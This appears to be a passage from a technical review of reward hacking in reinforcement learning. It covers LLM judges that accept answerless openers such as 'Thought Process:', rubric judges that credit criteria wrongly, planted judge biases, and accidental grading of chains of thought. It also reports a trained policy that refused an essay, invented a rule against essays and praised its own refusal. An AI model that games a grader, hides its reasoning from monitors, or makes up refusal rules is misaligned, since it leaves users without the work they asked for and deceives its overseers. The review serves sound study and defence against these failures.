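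The published precision and recall imply that Math-Verify accepted 93 of the 168 answers, and that 88 of those were wrong. A hybrid would repeat all 88 errors, because its model doesn't review answers the rule accepts. These errors suggest that a rule's near-perfect precision on short answers may not hold for complicated ones, though we can't tell from a sample of disputed cases how common such errors are.

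Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with three graders on two sets of questions, DeepScaleR and their own Principia Collection. The last two columns give average scores over eight test sets.

| Grader | Agreement with people on disputed cases | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Math-Verify | 6.0% | 28.7 | 16.3 |
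| General-verifier | 82.7% | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 30.5 | 31.8 |

The choice of grader made little difference on DeepScaleR, where most answers are numbers, but on the Principia Collection it determined whether training helped or hurt. Training with GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI with no special training as a grader, more than doubled the base model's score. Training with General-verifier, which had done well on DeepScaleR and in the runs by Huang and colleagues, left the policy worse than it started.

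Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect grader can seriously harm training. It seems more likely that the model learned to exploit the grader's errors than that the errors alone did the harm, because accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 12.5% to 0.4%, and random errors at such rates should only have slowed learning. This remains a guess, since the comparison gives final scores but no separate estimate of the true reward during training.

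GPT-OSS-120B also had the advantage of having written the reference answers for the Principia Collection. It generated them by majority vote over eight attempts and decided which of those attempts were equivalent. Another equally skilled grader might disagree with the references more often.

### Static accuracy as a guide to training

A judge that grades saved responses more accurately doesn't necessarily produce a better policy, so an afternoon of testing can't reliably replace days of training. Among the judges that Huang and colleagues trained with, the one with the lowest precision and recall gave the highest average on DeepScaleR, while the policy exploited a more accurate, fine-tuned version of the same judge. In the Principia runs, the most accurate grader did come first, but a judge with 82.7% agreement did worse than a rule with 6.0%, though the way the benchmark was built exaggerates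 the gap between those figures. These comparisons include too few graders to measure a correlation between accuracy and training results.

One reason is that a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. On Principia VerifyBench, the 3-billion-parameter version of CompassVerifier, another family of fine-tuned judges, agrees with people 81.6% of the time, about as often as general-verifier. But its precision and recall imply that it rejected 26 of the 75 correct answers and accepted only five of the 93 wrong ones, while general-verifier rejected about five correct answers and accepted 14 wrong ones. General-verifier has the higher J, roughly 0.8 against 0.6, so it should be the better choice under the theory of random errors. A developer worried about exploitation might still prefer CompassVerifier. Aggarwal and colleagues didn't train a policy with CompassVerifier, so it is untested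 which judge would work better in training.

Rankings also depend on the test set. Gupta and Joshi cite one study in which specialized judges were more accurate than general language models, although they missed valid variants of an answer. On Principia VerifyBench, the largest CompassVerifier, with 32 billion parameters, scored 91.7%, while Qwen3-4B, a general model an eighth of its size, scored 92.3%. In another test that Gupta and Joshi describe, general models lost about 20 points of accuracy on hard items, while the best systems lost 8.

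The larger problem is that saved responses are attempts to answer the question. Probably none of the 8,000 responses in the first test was a lone brace, so a judge could accept every lone brace without lowering its score. Attack tests cover part of this gap. They correctly singled out xVerify as robust, but they would also have ruled out the untrained DeepSeek judge, which later produced one of the best results.

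## An LLM judge that accepted empty answers

Huang and colleagues' policy exploited a small judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, but much larger judges can fail in the same way. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the only grader was a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters, and the policy learned to earn the reward without attempting the questions.

### The run that collapsed

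Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-7B policy on 30,000 questions from WebInstructSub, a collection gathered from the web. They used REINFORCE with normalized rewards and a small KL penalty, sampling four rollouts per question.

For each rollout, the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the reference answer and the policy's response, and returned YES (a reward of 1) or NO (a reward of 0). In an example from Zhao and colleagues, Ali has $21 and Leila gives him half of her $100, so the reference answer is 71. The judge accepts a response that contains only the word "Solution".

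The published prompt comes from later tests of judges, and the paper doesn't specify whether the training run used it. The prompt tells the judge to compare only the final answers, ignore differences in formatting, and output NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. The last instruction covers a response with no answer, but many judges accepted such responses.

Early in training, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose steeply. After training, Zhao and colleagues gave the policy 5,000 new questions. Its entire response was "Thought Process:" for 94.26% of them and, for another 3.00%, "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge still marked about 90% of the responses correct.

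At that acceptance rate, an opener earns 0.9 on average. Even with a judge that accepted every correct solution, a policy would have to solve more than 90% of the questions to earn more. The opener is also easy to find, because language models often begin a solution with such a phrase and the policy only has to stop there. A policy could write Egashira and colleagues' "Certainly" and still add correctly, but an opener by itself contains no answer, so the true reward must have fallen almost to zero.

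### Which judges accept a response with no answer

Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer: a space, a period, a comma, a colon, and six opening words or phrases, including "Solution" in four languages. They paired each response with about 18,000 questions from five test sets. Every acceptance is a false positive, so the results needed no human labels. The last column shows each judge's agreement (Cohen's kappa) with people on 500 ordinary responses.

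| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate for one phrase on one test set | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 76.9% | 92.0% | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | |
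| General-verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 0.70 |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | |

Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did, yet it accepted two thirds of the empty responses. A test on ordinary responses wouldn't have revealed the problem.

The highest acceptance rate for any one phrase matters more for training than the average across phrases, because a policy can get rewarded using a single phrase that works. General-verifier accepted "Thought process:" for 87.0% of questions from the AIME contests but "Solution" for 0.1%.

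Larger judges were not reliably better at rejecting empty responses. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model did slightly worse than the 8-billion one. In the Qwen2.5 family, the half-billion-parameter model was the smallest and accepted the fewest empty responses, but its agreement with people was only 0.10, so it was almost useless as a judge. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend mid-sized judges, but this pattern comes from one family, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted 76.9% of empty responses. Testing the particular judge seems safer than choosing by size.

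These results also weaken Huang and colleagues' suggestion that xVerify resisted attacks because it outputs only a verdict. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct output only a verdict here too, and it failed badly. The varied answers in xVerify's training data may have mattered more than its output format.

### Do large judges solve the question themselves?

Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4, used as a judge, sometimes ignored its instructions, solved the question itself and compared the reference answer with its own. If the two matched, it could accept an empty response. The researchers suggest that large judges tend to do this because they are good at solving problems, while very small judges mostly compare text and judges of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters accept loose similarities.

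To test the idea, they removed the question from the prompt, so the judge had nothing to solve. They separately tried letting the judge reason before its verdict and taking a majority vote over five attempts. The table gives average false positive rates. NaturalReasoning is a set of open-ended questions from many subjects.

| Judge | Setting | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
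| Qwen2.5-72B | Verdict only | 87.6% | 78.7% | 54.0% | 62.3% |
| | Verdict only, no question | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.0% | 50.1% |
| | Reasoning and voting | 95.5% | 81.0% | 38.1% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Verdict only | 12.8% | 22.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| | Verdict only, no question | 0.7% | 6.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| | Reasoning and voting | 87.6% | 51.6% | 4.2% | 23.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | Verdict only | 83.4% | 87.7% | 89.1% | 76.6% |

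Removing the question nearly eliminated false positives in mathematics, as the explanation predicts. The results with reasoning may be even better evidence for it. When the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was allowed to reason, it accepted empty responses to most of the easy GSM8K problems, about half of the MATH problems and hardly any of the AIME problems. One would expect this pattern from a judge that accepts whenever its own solution matches the reference.

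The explanation works less well for judges that give only a verdict. Llama-3-70B accepted the most empty responses on AIME, the hardest set, although it is unlikely to solve many such problems without writing out the steps. On NaturalReasoning, the large Qwen model still accepted half of the empty responses when it had no question to solve.

Perhaps these judges only check whether the reference looks like a plausible answer to the question, which is much easier than solving it. Pairing an empty response with a wrong but plausible reference could distinguish the two explanations. A judge should reject the response if it solves the problem, but would often accept it if it only checks plausibility. Zhao and colleagues don't report such a test, and they present their own explanation as a preliminary hypothesis.

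Reasoning and voting don't reliably fix the problem. Together they lowered the large Qwen model's overall rate from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised the smaller one's from 12.6% to 40.4%. Leaving out the question works better in mathematics, but the judge sometimes needs it. For example, a judge can't tell whether "5 m/s" matches a reference answer of "B" without seeing the options.

### Retraining a judge on truncated solutions

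Zhao and colleagues fixed the problem by adding examples of empty responses to a judge's training data. They started with an existing set of 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a response and a label from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The policy had fooled this same model, but here the model was labeling ordinary attempts, on which its labels agree well with people's.

They then drew 20,000 questions from this set and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode, median, and average", and labeled it NO. They checked that none of the ten test phrases appeared among the new examples. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass over all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM-7B.

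The table compares it with the original model and with a judge that other researchers fine-tuned on only the first 160,000 examples. VerifyBench-Hard is a public set of difficult grading cases with human labels.

| Judge | Average accepted | Highest rate | Agreement with people | Accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 | 80.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 160,000 examples | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 | 82.5% |
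| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 | 84.4% |

Fine-tuning on ordinary examples seems to have produced most of the reduction, although the original model also used a different prompt. Adding the truncated solutions removed most of the remaining false acceptances without making the judge noticeably worse at ordinary grading. A 32-billion-parameter version accepted 0.8% on average and 5.4% at worst, so the larger judge again wasn't safer.

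All of these figures come from tests on fixed responses. Zhao and colleagues report no training run with Master-RM as the grader, and Gupta and Joshi also list the repair as tested only offline. This is a serious gap, because training pushes a policy toward whatever the judge still accepts. The added examples are all single introductory sentences, so a policy might learn to pass with a longer passage that contains no answer, or with a phrase that normally ends a solution. Zhao and colleagues leave such closing phrases to future work.

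### Retrained judges in actual training

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) tested a different retrained judge in reinforcement learning. The judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered yes or no. They retrained it on 10,000 examples, half of which it should accept. The rest included ordinary wrong answers and strings known to fool judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, trained with GRPO for 500 steps on 500 problems, producing 8,000 rollouts per run.

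They ran ten random seeds with each judge on MATH and another ten on GSM8K. A run counted as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong responses, or 2.5% of the total.

| Questions | Judge | Collapsed runs | Mean false positives per run | Median | Correct share of accepted responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Original | 5 of 10 | 655 | 168 | 52.5% |
| | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 42 | 40 | 87.9% |
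| GSM8K | Original | 3 of 10 | 665 | 86 | 78.6% |
| | Retrained | 0 of 10 | 27 | 17 | 96.7% |

With the original judge, 88% of the false positives on the two datasets were completely empty responses. A few runs produced most of the false positives, and one GSM8K run produced 5,629 of the 13,190 across all twenty runs. Li and colleagues gave the policy no examples of strings that fool judges, so it found this exploit by itself.

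Retraining the judge reduced the number of empty responses it accepted from 11,594 to 74. This result comes from ten seeds per condition, so it is much stronger evidence than most results on judges, which come from single runs. In two of the ten MATH runs with the retrained judge, the average response still shrank to fewer than 30 words by the end, compared with five runs under the original judge, so a policy can stop writing full solutions even if the judge rarely rewards it for doing so.

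The exact counts are less certain than the overall difference. Li and colleagues decided whether a response was correct by searching it for the reference answer or a matching number. If the reference is 2, a wrong solution that contains a 2 anywhere passes this test. The test could also count a correct answer in unusual notation as a false positive.

Li and colleagues repeated the MATH experiment with a 7-billion-parameter policy and the original judge. Three runs had 96, 164 and 191 false positives, so none reached the threshold for collapse. They conclude that reward hacking persists with a stronger policy. However, many of the false positives could be ordinary misjudgments, because 85% of the accepted responses were correct, close to the figure for the retrained judge.

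Two further judges show how poorly offline tests can predict the result of training. With general-verifier as the grader, all five runs collapsed, and it wrongly accepted about half of all responses. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, general-verifier supplied one in its own reasoning and then marked the solution correct. This makes it more likely that exploitation also caused the poor results with general-verifier on Aggarwal and colleagues' Principia questions.

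Omni-Judge, by contrast, accepted a single space as the answer to 49.4% of MATH questions in tests by Zhao and colleagues. But it rejected the empty responses that Li and colleagues' policy produced, and training didn't collapse. The two groups may have formatted the input differently. If so, that is reason enough to test a judge with the exact prompt and code that training will use.

### What the judge should see

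Zhao and colleagues' published prompt gives the judge the policy's whole response. If a program had extracted the final answer first, it would have found none in "Thought process:" and could have returned 0 without calling the judge. Showing the judge only the final answer also gives the policy less text with which to influence the judge. But this doesn't remove every weakness, since the policy in Huang and colleagues' runs earned rewards with a single brace as its answer.

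Hiding the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer) from the judge also has a safety rationale. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes that an automated monitor read this reasoning and flag signs of harmful behavior. Training rewards final outputs that don't show an intention to misbehave, so the reasoning may reveal an intention that the output conceals. If a judge also penalizes suspicious reasoning, the policy can raise its reward by behaving better or by no longer writing down its intentions, and the judge may not be able to tell which happened.

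OpenAI aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it found that graders had accidentally done so for several models. Its analyses showed no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It expects that enough training pressure of this kind would reduce monitorability. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, mostly agrees with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

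Anthropic had a similar problem while training its Mythos model. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites the company's own report that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. Keeping the reasoning ungraded therefore requires a program that removes it from the judge's input and regular checks that the program works.

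Even when the judge can't see the reasoning, a reward for the final answer still reinforces the reasoning that led to it. The pressure is only indirect, because reasoning that merely looks good doesn't increase the reward.

A judge given only the final answer can't detect bad reasoning behind a correct one. For R1, DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while its safety model scored the whole response, including the reasoning. For questions with a reference answer, hiding the reasoning from the judge still seems the better default. Where users need an explanation, as doctors do, the policy can include one in its final answer for the judge to grade.

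### Simple guards and panels of judges

The simplest guard is a rule that gives an empty response a reward of 0 before it reaches the judge. In the runs by Li and colleagues, this rule would have caught 11,594 of the 13,190 false positives from the original judge. The remaining 1,596 average about 80 per run, which is still more than with the retrained judge. Li and colleagues didn't train with this guard, and the policies might have found another exploit once empty responses received no reward.

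Requiring an answer that a program can extract is a stronger defense than a list of forbidden openers, because new wording is easy to find. The collapsed policy in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* wrote at least 13 different openers. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." for 50.0% of GSM8K questions, although that phrase wasn't among the original ten. The extraction requirement covers all of these phrases, but it also rejects correct responses that don't follow the format.

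Developers can also test a judge on a few empty responses before training and monitor response length during training. A sudden drop to 30 tokens is a reason to read some rollouts, but it doesn't prove hacking, because the policy may have learned to be concise.

Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. If nine judges each err 20% of the time, their majority is wrong in about 2% of cases when their errors are independent, but in 20% when they always err together. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the verdicts of nine leading models carried about as much information as two independent votes. More elaborate ways of combining the verdicts closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study they cite, a method that accounts for shared biases beat majority voting on most benchmarks and neutralized two of the empty phrases. Neither study tested its panel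 in reinforcement learning.

A badly chosen panel of judges would help little. The published acceptance rates for "Thought process:" on MATH were 87.8% for Qwen2.5-72B, 88.7% for Llama-3-70B and 89.3% for Llama-3-8B. A majority vote of the three would have accepted the phrase for at least 82.9% of the questions, regardless of how their individual acceptances overlap.

Requiring all judges to agree is safer, because the panel can't accept more answers than its strictest judge. Adding o1, which accepted the phrase for 10.8% of these questions, would limit the panel to that rate. But a unanimous panel rejects every correct answer that any one judge rejects, and running four judges on every rollout costs far more than retraining one.

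## LLM judges that score answers against a rubric

The judges in the last two sections compared each response with a reference answer. That works poorly for a question such as how to treat a patient, because good answers differ in wording and detail, and a response can be partly right. Developers can instead give the judge a rubric with weighted criteria for that particular question. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the marks:

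reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Pan and colleagues point out that when a task has no checkable answer, any reward only approximates what the designer wants, so the risk of reward hacking is higher.

### How one wrong credit changes a ranking

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a training question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) in the first four hours. A standard formula puts the total requirement at 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with only about 150 mEq because rapid correction is risky.

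The table uses four of the question's seven criteria, with the weights from the training runs. The two rollouts are invented. Rollout A recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation. Rollout B calculates 780 mEq, recommends giving all of it, and adds that doctors should watch for overcorrection.

| Criterion | Weight | Rollout A | Rollout B | Rollout B with one grading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
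| Uses the formula correctly | 1.0 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Explains that the first dose is only a partial correction, to avoid overcorrection | 0.7 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Notes that the patient's values indicate severe acidosis | 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met |
| Reward | 3.0 | 1.7 / 3.0 = 0.57 | 1.3 / 3.0 = 0.43 | 2.0 / 3.0 = 0.67 |

In the last column, the judge credits rollout B with the third criterion because it contains the word "overcorrection", which ranks B above rollout A. If the group contained only these two rollouts, A's GRPO advantage would change from +1 to −1 and B's from −1 to +1, so training would reinforce the dangerous dose.

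### Writing rubrics from reference answers

Gunjal and colleagues built rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions. A language model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) used each question and its reference answer to write an average of 7.5 criteria. It labeled each criterion as essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9), which is a mistake the response should avoid.

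The paper's experiments trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. In one version, a program computed the weighted sum of the scores for each criterion. In another, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single score from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. Rubrics written for each question also did better than a fixed list of general criteria.

Gunjal and colleagues also ran a comparison on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. They trained on 3,500 of its prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

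| Basis of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating, with no reference answer or rubric | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with the reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |

Gunjal and colleagues say even their weakest rubric significantly beat the reference answer, but the difference is 0.3 points. They also report 37.2% for what appears to be the same setup as the 35.9% run, so gaps of about a point mean little. A rubric alone worked about as well as a reference answer alone, and combining them added about four points.

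HealthBench is a favorable test for this method because it also grades with rubrics. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training reward and scored the benchmark, so a policy that had learned to exploit flaws in its grading would have received an inflated score. GPQA Diamond mostly avoids this problem because its questions are multiple-choice. On that benchmark, the rubric-trained policy scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on overall ratings.

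### Criteria that the judge credits wrongly

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed study of how rubric rewards fail, also uses GPT-4o-mini as its weak judge. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) scored the same responses against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

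Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked for criteria that the training judge marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous checkpoint. They counted one of these new marks as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Questions | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
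| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Medical policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak judge, so the rise wasn't limited to small policies.

Part of the rise may have a harmless cause. Once a policy stops improving, more of its new credits come from borderline verdicts that flip between checkpoints, and a weak judge gets many of those wrong. But other measures also got worse. The medical policy's HealthBench score, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450 while the weak judge's reward kept rising. The policy still kept about 80% of its gain, so this failure was much milder than the collapse in the runs with empty answers.

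The policy earned wrong credits through ordinary grading mistakes, without needing strange tricks. GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 wrong credits, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a compound criterion, and in 35%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied or left out. In the remaining 29%, the response covered a related idea or the general topic instead of the required point. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training.

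The panel is an imperfect standard. On a separate set of responses graded by medical and science experts, GPT-OSS-120B and the panel members all had F1 scores of about 0.80 against the experts' verdicts. Some of GPT-OSS-120B's apparent errors may therefore reflect a stricter panel. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.76 on the medical questions and 0.75 on the science questions, a small gap given how much the training results differed between the two judges.

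Running three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a warning sign that needs no judge. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing the rubric. In training with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking within 100 steps of when the panel's reward peaked.

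### Faults that the rubric doesn't cover

Suppose a third rollout meets all four bicarbonate criteria but also recommends a drug that would harm the patient. Even a faultless judge would give it 1.0, because none of the criteria covers the drug. A more accurate judge can't correct this omission in the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for omissions by comparing the final medical policy from the strong-judge run with the untrained model. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, the same three models preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They gave these average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7:

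| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The 78.4% figure probably overstates the problem. When judging without a rubric, the judges were told to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, accurate response, which favors the untrained model. On HealthBench prompts, the panel's overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41, and a majority of the panel preferred the untrained model in about 57% of the comparisons that Mahmoud and colleagues counted. No humans rated the responses. Still, all three judges found the trained policy more complete but less accurate and worse overall.

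A likely cause is that the rubrics mostly reward adding things. Criteria that require certain content, disclaimers or style carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, responses went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, and from 51.6% of the second kind to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which are easy to append to any medical answer.

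Among responses to the same question, those that met more of the content-adding criteria also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims, but the proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost unrelated to these criteria. The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it made more claims. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain the policy with more criteria against errors.

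Gunjal and colleagues trained with and without pitfall criteria, and the HealthBench score was 37.2% both times. They suggest that a model writes poor pitfall criteria because it has to anticipate the policy's mistakes. HealthBench may also be a weak test of these criteria, since about three quarters of the weight in its rubrics is for things an answer should include. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty rubrics before training.

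Developers can tell judge errors from rubric omissions by changing the judge and the rubric separately. If a stronger judge gives a lower score with the same rubric, the training judge was probably too lenient. If strong judges change their preference when the rubric is removed, the rubric probably omits something important. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the overall rating without a rubric fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. More than half of the decline with the weak judge thus seems to come from judge errors, and rubric omissions may explain much of the rest.

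### Biases planted in a judge

A real judge has many biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO and added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a second judge detected a chosen feature. They used the score without the bonus as an estimate of the true reward.

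The experiments tested four features on two datasets, VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (medical questions). The table shows the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

| Rewarded feature | VerInstruct | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words, such as "empower" or "feel free" | 116 | 91 |
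| Kind wishes or reassuring closings | Never | 68 |
| A fixed three-part layout | 301 | Never |
| Praise of the response itself | 478 | 460 |

"Never" here means not within the length of the run. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy used those two features too rarely to learn from the bonus. Within each dataset, the policy learned early to exploit features that initially appeared about as often in good responses as in bad ones. It learned to exploit self-praise, which was more common in bad responses, later. This pattern resembles Egashira and colleagues' conditional advantage, but it comes from only six runs.

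Self-praise did harm even though it started late. The policy trained with that bias scored 36.1% on HealthBench, below the untrained model's 42.8%, while the policy trained without a planted bias scored 47.4%. The policies that learned the favored words or closings scored 44.4% and 43.2%, so they lost most of the benefit of training but stayed slightly above the untrained model.

Wang and colleagues also had an AI agent search the training logs for the step where the hacking began. The agent had access to the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The best version's estimate was off by 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor, which examined responses one step at a time, found no hacking in three of the six runs. A phrase like "feel free to ask" looks suspicious only once it spreads across many responses.

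### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reasons before scoring is harder to exploit. They had GPT-OSS-120B score a large set of responses from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce those scores. Some of these smaller judges output only a score, while others also learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B then served as the "gold-standard" judge of the policies trained with the smaller judges.

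Every policy trained with a score-only judge hacked it: the training reward approached the maximum of 9 while the score from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed the drop. Giving a 14-billion-parameter judge a rubric for each prompt raised its agreement with the gold standard from 87.8 to 89.7 out of 100, but the policies still hacked it. A reasoning judge with 8 billion parameters had almost the same agreement, 89.3, but policies trained with it also scored highly with the gold-standard judge.

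A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with a reasoning judge earned misleadingly high scores. Liu and colleagues read 100 of its responses and found the same trick throughout. For example, when asked for an essay on habits for success, the policy refused, invented a rule against writing essays, and added a note praising its refusal. GPT-OSS-120B kept rewarding this trick even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against it. GPT-4.1, the judge on the Arena-Hard benchmark, also rewarded it, giving the policy 89.6% in creative writing, above Gemini 2.5's 85.2%.

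So the reasoning judges didn't prevent reward hacking, and the policy trained with them learned an exploit that also worked on the model meant to measure the true reward. Studies that rely on a stronger judge to detect hacking could miss similar exploits. One such study is *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes omitting random criteria at each step so that the policy never optimizes the same rubric twice, and checks for hacking with a stronger judge from another model family.

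It also limits what we can conclude from Mahmoud and colleagues' good results with GPT-OSS-120B, because their main runs ended at about 475 steps, whereas Liu and colleagues' policies discovered their most effective strategies after roughly 700 to 1,000. A detailed rubric may offer some protection, since a refusal doesn't meet a criterion such as recommending 150 mEq of bicarbonate, but neither group tested a strong judge with a detailed rubric for that long.

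### Formatting, length and self-praise

The evidence that policies exploit LLM judges is clearest for self-praise. Policies learned it in both runs where Wang and colleagues planted a reward for it, and it appeared without a planted reward in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

The evidence on headings and lists is weaker. The policy exploited Wang and colleagues' three-part layout, which could use headings or bold labels, on only one of two datasets. The layout spread slowly even there, perhaps because Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Wang and colleagues didn't count plain numbered or bulleted lists as exploitation, because many tasks call for them.

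Responses in Mahmoud and colleagues' strong-judge medical run grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, although length was not a planted feature. This growth doesn't prove that the judge favored length for its own sake, because a longer answer can legitimately meet more criteria. The share of style and communication criteria met rose only from 54.2% to 59.9%, so these criteria contributed little.

None of the three 2026 studies isolated the effect of formatting on a judge's score, which would require grading the same content in different layouts. The closest measurement comes from a policy that Liu and colleagues trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses. The policy beat the baseline on Arena-Hard more than 95% of the time. With "style control", a statistical correction for length and formatting, it scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The correction therefore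 lowered its scores by at least 4.2 and 8.8 points, but it adjusts for length as well as formatting, and the policy's responses contained many other tricks.

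## Embedding similarity as a reward for free-form answers

A rubric judge needs criteria for every question and a run of a language model for every rollout. If a dataset already contains a well-written answer to each question, such as a tutor's explanation, the developer can use a reward that takes less work and compute. An encoder measures how close the policy's response is in meaning to the reference answer, and the policy is rewarded for being close. However, a response can be close to the reference and still be wrong.

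### From two texts to one number

An encoder splits a text into tokens and computes a vector for each token that also depends on the words around it. It then merges these vectors into one, often by averaging them. The score is again the cosine of the angle between the response's vector g and the reference's vector r, so identical texts score 1:

cosine similarity = (g · r) / (|g| × |r|)

Which sentences an encoder treats as similar depends on how it was trained. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Ziyin Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained theirs on pairs of Chinese and Tibetan sentences. The training moved the embeddings of a sentence and its translation closer together, and moved them away from those of the other sentences in the same batch. Most of those other sentences were presumably about something else,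 so an encoder trained this way sees many examples that help it distinguish topics, but few that help it distinguish "the heart is enlarged" from "the heart is not enlarged".

### Explanations for an Italian entrance exam

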